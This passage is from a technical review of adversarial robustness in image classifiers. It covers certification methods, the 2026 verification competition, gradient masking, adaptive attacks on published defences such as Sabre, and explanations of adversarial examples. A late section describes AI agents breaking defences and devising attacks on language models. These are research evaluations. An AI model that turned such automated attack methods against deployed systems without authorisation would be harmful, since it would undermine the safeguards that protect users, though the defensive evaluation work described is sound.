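The formula works because moving the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. This lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most d/σ, however erratic the original classifier is. With σ = 0.5, each unit of distance lowers this value by at most 2, so a starting value of 2.33 can't fall to zero, where the label could lose its majority, until the picture has moved by about 1.16.

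Nobody knows p_A exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, it takes 688 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. The certified radius grows slowly with more samples. With σ = 0.5, it is about 1.60 if 10,000 copies all get the same label and about 1.91 if 100,000 do.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, who work on the rival Lipschitz method, object in *LipNeXt* (2026) that smoothing can certify a picture wrongly. They say the error rate is usually below 0.1% but consider even that too high where security is critical. They also object that smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of network runs per picture, which has limited most tests to 1,000 pictures or fewer. The second objection seems more serious for most uses, since few other parts of a working system are 99.9% reliable.

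An L2 certificate also covers a smaller L-infinity ball, whose radius is the L2 radius divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 1.16 converts to an L-infinity radius of about 5.3/255. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the same L2 radius converts to only about 0.8/255, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes L-infinity results from this kind of conversion as state of the art, and it lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for L2.

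| Method | Usual norm | Work per picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | L-infinity | seconds to many minutes | proof, counterexample or timeout |
| Interval bound propagation | L-infinity | about two network runs | proof or no answer |
| Lipschitz bounds | L2 | one network run | proven radius, sometimes tiny |
| Randomized smoothing | L2 | thousands of network runs or more | radius that holds with high probability |

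### What certified accuracy guarantees

Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack that stays inside the ball.

The theorem assumes that any two natural pictures with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label stays the same throughout the ball around each natural picture. If a picture counts towards certified accuracy, the classifier gives its true label everywhere in the ball around it. The true label does not change there, so the classifier is right wherever in the ball the attacker moves the picture. Only the remaining pictures can produce errors.

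Suppose pictures are points on a line, with a cat at 0, a dog at 1 and an ε of 0.6. The cat and dog are not separated, because an attacker can move either one to 0.5, where no single answer is right for both. Mangal and colleagues note that every classifier faces a conflict between accuracy and robustness when the separation condition fails, but they report that standard datasets satisfy it.

The theorem is about all the pictures a classifier might be given, but researchers measure certified accuracy on a test set. The gap is small if the test set is a large random sample. For 10,000 pictures, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that certified accuracy over all pictures is no more than about 1.2 percentage points below the measured figure. Accuracy under attack has no comparable guarantee, because a larger test set does not make the attack stronger.

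A second theorem covers systems that check each incoming picture and refuse to answer without a certificate. If an attacker has moved a picture by at most ε and the system still answers, the original picture lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label. The attacker therefore can't change the label this way, but may be able to make the system refuse many pictures.

Mangal and colleagues also discuss a 2023 result by their co-author Klas Leino. For any data that satisfy the separation condition, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify, with a Lipschitz check that gives its exact robust radius at every point. The three properties therefore don't conflict in principle. The result does not show that training can find such a function, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that representing one may take a larger network than robustness alone would.

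### Certified accuracy from 2017 to 2026

A year after Wong and Kolter's work, Gowal and colleagues compared interval training with an extended version of the earlier method. They raised the best certified accuracy for a single network on CIFAR-10 from 21.8% to 32.0% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. On MNIST, the best certified accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.8% at a radius of 0.1, and from 80.7% to about 92% at 0.3. They also trained the first provably robust network for ImageNet, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was 6.1% at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

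Progress at the usual CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, has been slow since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with recent methods. The better of the two for 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.5% and a clean accuracy of 57.2%. At the much smaller radius of 2/255, the best certified accuracy is 66.0%, with a clean accuracy of 83.5%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the best certified accuracy is 28.4% at 1/255. These are one researcher's networks and may not be records, but they suggest that eight years of work on this family of methods added only a few points of certified accuracy at 8/255.

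Lipschitz networks have improved faster in L2. Hu and colleagues collected earlier results and added those of their own network, LipNeXt. LipNeXt updates orthogonal matrices directly during training, which takes little enough compute for networks with one or two billion weights. It also uses shifts instead of convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, with or without a change of sign.

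| Dataset | L2 radius | Cayley (2021) | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 61.4% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 32.1% | 42.5% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training pictures | 36/255 | – | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training pictures | 108/255 | – | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | – | 37.6% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | – | 22.4% |

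The 81.7% is not comparable to a robust accuracy from RobustBench, because it is for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is less than a third of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. The table also leaves out smoothing and some strong competing methods. AOL, a Lipschitz network from 2022, reaches 49.0% on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 without generated images, although its clean accuracy is 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

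Clean accuracy falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt model for a radius of 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and the model for a radius of 1 has 41.0%. LiResNet, an earlier network, had a clean accuracy of only 18.8% at a radius of 1, with 14.2% of ImageNet pictures certified.

Wider models and more training data both raise certified accuracy. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference. Brau and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so repeated gains soon require very large training sets.

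### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest for programs that verify neural networks. The organisers run every program on rented machines of equal cost. They award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deduct 150 for a wrong answer. The contest is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 16 sets of problems in the main track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 edition had 24.

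The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 92%. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs PGD and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting, still settled 46%.

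The 94% does not mean that verification is nearly solved, because the people who propose problems choose networks and time limits that give the programs a fair chance. Each of the two vision transformers in the contest, for instance, has fewer than 80,000 weights, and their problems use CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of just 1/255. One network has 138 million weights, but it accounts for only 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change.

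Many of the problems involve networks that don't process pictures, such as ones that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, predict flows in a power grid or estimate how long a machine part will last. The same programs handle all of these, which supports the view of the norm ball as a testbed for verification. But practical problems also influenced the development of verifiers. The aircraft problems come from Katz and colleagues' 2017 work, so verifiers dealt with a practical safety question from early on.

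### Do certificates make a system secure?

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. A certificate for an incoming picture guarantees that every picture within some distance of it gets the same label, whether or not that label is right. If an attacker has already pushed a picture well into a wrong class's region, the classifier may certify the wrong label.

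This is consistent with Mangal and colleagues' theorem about systems that refuse to answer, because the two papers assume different attackers. Suppose a system certifies a picture with a radius of 0.5. If an attacker moved the picture by 0.3, the original lies inside the certified ball and has the same label. If the attacker moved it by 2, the original lies outside the ball, and the certificate doesn't cover it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified radius, but they object that a deployed system can't check whether the attacker did.

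They also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the certified region when they search for a failure. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is sensible, but the guarantee holds even if the certificates leak, since an attacker must still go outside the ball to find a failure.

Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly about "security theater", in which users hear the word "guarantee" and drop other protections. They argue this largely by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data, where vague promises have sometimes served as advertising. Their worry is about how people describe certificates, not the mathematics. They agree that any certified improvement still makes a model safer. They think the false confidence could outweigh this gain, but they do not measure either.

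Software errors are a more direct threat, because a theorem about exact numbers may fail for a program that rounds them. Brau and colleagues report that James Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the code of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. A common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 0.8 and the true constant is 1, the radius is 25% too large. Brau and colleagues raise the same concern about LipNeXt, which uses low-precision arithmetic to save computation.

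The competition had similar trouble. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, but until then users have to trust the code that issued a certificate.

Exact methods are particularly slow. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which leading verifiers needed up to five minutes per picture to settle 80% of cases on a small network. They conclude that certification is mainly useful when training prepares the network for it. Even then, it can be slow. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 pictures, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

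These timeouts can hide which network is better. For CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, Kaulen's narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, against 60.3% for the wider one. But the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of pictures for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider. If both networks are robust on all of those pictures, the wider one is better, with 74.6% against 72.6%.

Lipschitz networks need only one run to produce a certificate, yet few working systems use certificates of any kind. Cullen and colleagues blame research code that is far from ready for deployment and a lack of fair comparisons between methods. VNN-COMP, for example, does not cover smoothing or Lipschitz networks, so a company couldn't use it to choose among all four approaches. Low accuracy may be a bigger obstacle. The LipNeXt model that certifies 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 1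 mislabels 59% of all ImageNet pictures when nobody is attacking. Users would have to accept that error rate in everyday use in exchange for protection against attacks that may never come.

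## Did a fixed ball make it possible to tell working defences from broken ones?

Most published defences come without certificates, so their reported robustness is only as reliable as the attacks used to test them. The claim that the norm-ball problem is well posed therefore depends largely on whether other people can check the reported results.

### Why attacks in the ball are easy to check

Nicholas Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defences, compares neural networks with ordinary software in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled program to find its bugs, so people have to find them one by one. Training a network already requires gradients, and PGD needs little else, so anyone who can train a network can also attack it.

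The fixed radius makes a successful attack easy to verify. A reader can measure the change to each picture and run the network once on the altered version, without having to trust or understand the attack.

The ball also helps researchers notice when an attack is too weak. Carlini and colleagues list several checks, most of which rest on the fact that a stronger attacker has every option a weaker one has. A larger radius should never raise accuracy under attack. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and an attack with many steps should work at least as well as an attack with one.

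With a large enough radius, an attacker can defeat any defence. In L-infinity, 0.5 is enough. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle. The classifier must then give every picture the same label, so with ten equally common classes it is right at most 10% of the time. A paper that reports higher accuracy at this radius has made a mistake, whatever its defence is.

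### Gradient masking

The ball provides the fixed budget and the checks, but the gradients depend on the network, and a designer can spoil them, often by accident. A defence masks its gradients if failures remain but the gradients no longer lead an attack to them.

Suppose the designer of the linear cat classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel value then almost never affects the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. PGD has no direction to follow, and the cat photograph appears safe.

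Suppose the attacker ignores the rounding and shifts every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction, as before. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about 31% of them cross a rounding boundary, and each of those changes by 0.1. The average change is 0.31 × 0.1, or about 8/255, the same as without rounding. The score again drops by about 0.96 and the label flips, so the rounding stopped PGD without making the classifier more robust.

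Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this trick into a general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get its output, but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the example, the attacker computes the gradient as if there were no rounding. If a defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. A third group of defences passes the picture through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can get around these by rewriting the problem in other variables.

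Athalye and colleagues tested nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training and held up as claimed. One of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

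One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one. A sign of this was already in their own results, where adversarial pictures made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack with full access to the defended network did.

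Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs but said they might not catch every case. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that some defences that add random noise can show none of the signs even though their apparent robustness comes from masking.

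### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defence, using full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tried such attacks on their own defences in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

A fixed ball was not enough to tell working defences from broken ones. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The team chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate in the whole field, but they chose them before knowing the results and reported every one.

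One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masked its gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture changes which values survive, so the loss jumps around and the gradient at any point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. The designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points near the picture at each of the attack's 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

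Another defence tried to detect adversarial pictures, partly by looking for abnormally high confidence in the chosen label. PGD tends to produce such confidence because it pushes the loss as high as it can. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for changes that gave a picture the same class scores as an ordinary picture from another class, and made sure the result persisted under random noise. The detector caught none of the pictures changed this way, though its designers had reported detecting 71% of attacks.

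Neither attack needed a new kind of tool. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own.

### The Sabre case

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a paper by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras for its 2024 meeting. Their defence, Sabre, filters noise out of an input and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

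Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out that the defence paper's figures could not be right. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle and no classifier can exceed about 10%. On a spoken-word dataset, it reported 84% accuracy without an attack and about 95% under PGD. The designers replied that their filter also removes noise from unaltered inputs. Carlini answered that, if so, doing nothing would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

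The code went through four versions, and Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke each of them with a tiny edit.

1. The original evaluation code used BPDA on the filter, although the filter already had a usable gradient. Carlini removed the approximation, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The designers accepted this result.
2. The designers added a rounding step that their paper had not described. They had written it so that it would have a gradient, but a bug made that gradient point away from the failures almost everywhere. Carlini applied BPDA to this step, and the attack succeeded every time on a CIFAR-10 network trained with the designers' code.
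3. The next version changed about 300 lines and rounded values to eight levels. Carlini switched the rounding off during the search, switched it back on to score the result, and again got 0%. This took less than a day.
4. The last version had no rounding at all. Running the supplied PGD attack on it raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, so that each step went the opposite way, and accuracy fell to 4%.

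Carlini's talk includes a recording of the fourth break, in which a classifier's accuracy drops from 92% on clean images to 5% after the one-character change. Carlini suggests that retraining may have made the gradient point backwards, but does not establish the cause. This history comes mostly from Carlini. Carlini sent the designers the adversarial pictures, but they did not confirm the fourth break.

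Part of the dispute was about what "adaptive attacks" meant. The Sabre paper said the defence was robust to them. Sabre's designers explained that they meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. They had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work. The existing attacks they ran included AutoAttack.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because results from PGD depend heavily on settings that each researcher has to choose. It runs four attacks with the same settings every time:

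- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and returns to the best point found so far;
- the same search with a different loss;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and looks only at the class scores, so it needs no gradients.

A picture counts as robust only if all four fail.

The second attack uses a different loss to deal with a form of masking that is easy to miss. Suppose the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1. The usual loss converts scores into probabilities, which gives the correct class 87%. If the designer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein divide the correct class's lead over second place by its lead over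 third. That ratio is 2/4, or 0.5, before and after the multiplication.

AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published networks that make no random choices. For the remaining network, the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for thirteen networks and more than 30 for eight of them. The table compares some of the broken defences with plain adversarial training, all on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of about 8/255.

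| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | After a better attack | Better attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures first | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Sabre, first version | 93% | 0% | Carlini |
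| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47% | 44% | Croce and Hein |

In one case, a proof shows that AutoAttack's estimate was close to the true robust accuracy. An MNIST network trained for certification kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.3, and a verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 points. Few networks allow such a tight comparison.

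RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and colleagues run it on each submitted network instead of relying on the designers' figures. They also list results from stronger attacks that other people find. They exclude networks that have generally zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture. These rules make the rankings more trustworthy, but partly by leaving out the kinds of defence that are hardest to test.

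AutoAttack can still overstate robustness. It measured 18.5% accuracy for a k-winners-take-all network with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence had already reduced it to almost zero. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since a search without gradients should rarely find adversarial examples that they missed.

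*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) collects several later examples. An attack by Guo and colleagues beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. The same year, Kassis and colleagues found that defences using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean pictures collapse once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and takes enough random samples.

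The remaining error is probably small for ordinary adversarial training. Croce and colleagues compared attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and the best two differed by only 0.03 points. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, to be used alongside adaptive attacks, but the Sabre paper treated it as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

### Testing defences with AI agents

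Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. That reasoning applies more to a fixed program than to an AI agent, which can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break defences. They started from more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. Most of the code would not run even after hours of work, which left 51 working implementations. They added 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to break defences. An agent succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean inputs.

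| Model running the agent | 51 research implementations | 24 course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |

The agents had to run each defence, give it usable gradients, try a single gradient step, and then try many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, gave 22 of them usable gradients, and successfully attacked 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version did not have. Messy code therefore caused many of the failures, and masked gradients caused others. The agent never correctly repaired a gradient that existed but pointed the wrong way.

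The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The scores date from March 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, because much stronger models have appeared since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. If agents become equally good at attacking image defences, designers and reviewers could run an adaptive attack on every defence before publication.

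### How much did the fixed ball help?

An expert who examined a false claim could usually refute it quickly. ME-Net, a defence that processes pictures much as Sabre does, appeared in December 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues broke it two months later. Carlini says that two days are enough to tell whether a new defence against adversarial images works, and doubts that anyone could do the same for a language model. This is one expert's estimate, and a defence that survives two days of testing may still fail later. The estimate also applies only when working code is available. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

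But somebody has to test the defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. By 2024 Carlini thought that hundreds of people had the skills to do this, and he offered to buy dinner for the first person to break the next defence at a top security conference. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

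This record counts against the strong version of the first claim, that a well-posed problem lets researchers compare defences fairly. For years readers could not rank two defences by their published numbers, and AutoAttack appeared only in 2020, seven years after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. Robust accuracy was exactly defined but hard to measure, and designers had little incentive to find attacks that would defeat their own defences.

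But much of the blame belongs to reviewing and research practice, because the errors in the Sabre paper were visible in its figures. When Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist and images from the paper and asked it to name something concerning, it identified both the impossible accuracy at 0.5 and the rise in accuracy under attack. The fixed ball made those errors demonstrable. Without an agreed radius, there would have been no 10% limit to exceed, and Sabre's designers could have dismissed each of Carlini's attacks by saying it changed the pictures too much.

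## Does failing inside the ball reveal a deeper fault?

An accurate image classifier with no defence fails on almost every picture under a competent attack. Defenders of the norm-ball problem say this reveals something badly wrong with how networks recognise images. Whether they are right depends on why the failures exist, and researchers have several explanations, which locate the fault in different places.

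### The argument from conceptual soundness

Mangal and colleagues call a model conceptually sound if it relies on high-level features that people would accept as reasons for its answers. They illustrate this with Klas Leino's thought experiment about two classifiers. One recognises dogs from the dog itself, while the other has learned to associate tennis balls with dogs, so it labels a cat with a tennis ball as a dog. The second classifier makes this mistake because it uses the wrong concept, and good accuracy on ordinary dog pictures would hide the problem.

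Mangal and colleagues argue that every adversarial example must be a failure of this kind. The perturbation means nothing to a person but changes the network's answer, so they conclude that the network must have learned some "ill-conceived concept" that the perturbation triggers.

The change's effect on the answer is not enough to show that the network uses a bad concept. Suppose that each of the 3,072 pixel values is 0.01 higher on average in cat pictures than in dog pictures, and that each varies independently by about 0.1 from picture to picture. A classifier adds up all the values and draws its boundary halfway between the average totals for cats and dogs. The average cat total is then 15.4 above the boundary, while totals typically vary by only 5.5, so the classifier is right about 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who lowers every value by 8/255 lowers the total by 96, and the classifier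 then labels practically every cat picture a dog.

All the evidence in this example is genuine, and the best way to use it is to add it all up. The failure shows that the classifier and a person rely on different evidence, but showing that the classifier's evidence is bad requires a further argument.

### Predictive patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real photographs contain evidence of this kind. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change. The total in the cat and dog example is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor ears or tails over other patterns that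 predict the label equally well.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features.

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. They attacked each training picture, changing it slightly until the network gave it a chosen wrong label. On CIFAR-10 the changes had an L2 size of at most 0.5.
3. They relabelled each picture with that wrong label, so that the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person.
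4. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

One version used random wrong labels. Another used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible content under this rule would get every dog in the test set wrong.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
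|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The new networks scored far higher, although a person would have learned nothing true from the networks' training images.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until both produced nearly the same activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way, with no attacks, and it was substantially robust on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to adjust the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost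 no robustness. So the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

This account also explains why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues built the fixed-rule collection by attacking a ResNet-50, then trained five network designs on it. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

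### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several responses published in the journal *Distill*, showed that attacks can add faint traces of robust features to a picture, and that these explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label version. For instance, if a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attack that pushes a picture toward "cat" may raise that feature slightly. With random labels, this rise is the feature's only connection to the label, so a network can learn from it. The fixed-rule version avoids this problem because its robust features point strongly to the wrong answer.

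Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on ordinary test pictures. He concluded that the original experiment was a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that such errors carry real information. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second model trained on that label can learn the same association. This reply seems right, but it also makes learning from wrong labels less mysterious than it first appears.

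Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack pushed a picture toward a wrong label on one network while keeping ten similar networks correct. In the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment with these pictures, and the network trained on them scored just 2.5% on the ordinary test set.

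Nakkiran also built a task that has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The pictures are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01, though the same network was robust when he stopped training early. The network had to change its answer sharply between nearly identical pictures to fit the wrong labels.

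Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Better training might remove every failure if all of them were bugs of the kind Nakkiran described. But a network that exploits genuine patterns is doing what its training rewards, so fixing bugs won't be enough. This is the best support in these experiments for calling the fault deep, although the fault then lies in the training objective, which doesn't specify which patterns people consider relevant.

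The useful patterns may also be less general than they look. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested them in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts. They found non-robust features much less useful there than robust ones, and describe the non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one style of training. Self-supervised networks trained only on robust features were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack, so removing non-robust features from the training data does not reliably produce robustness.

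### Ordinary errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples follow from the ordinary mistakes classifiers make when random noise corrupts a picture. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small rate of such mistakes means that there is an error very close to the original picture.

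For a linear classifier the relationship is exact. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ (below one half), the L2 distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function that appears in the certificates from randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. On CIFAR-10, however, a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away from the original, because small changes to 3,072 values add up. An attacker therefore needs a change about 24 times smaller than the noise that causes an error once in a hundred tries.

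Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked whether they behave like linear models. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the relationship was close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. In two-dimensional slices through the space of pictures, the errors found by random noise and by PGD often belonged to the same connected region.

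On this view, adversarial examples are unsurprising. They are the nearest members of a set of errors that random noise also produces, and making them rarer requires reducing the network's errors on noisy pictures. This explains why the errors are so close to the original picture, but not why networks make more mistakes on noisy pictures than people do.

### Features that share the same neurons

More recent explanations are based on how the network represents features internally. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers called activations, and many researchers think a network represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of these lists. A list of 20 numbers allows only 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps usually do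 little harm because few features are active in any one picture.

An attacker can exploit small overlaps between features. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the reading for "wheel", but raising all 100 adds 0.5. Small changes to many pixels add up in the same way in a linear classifier.
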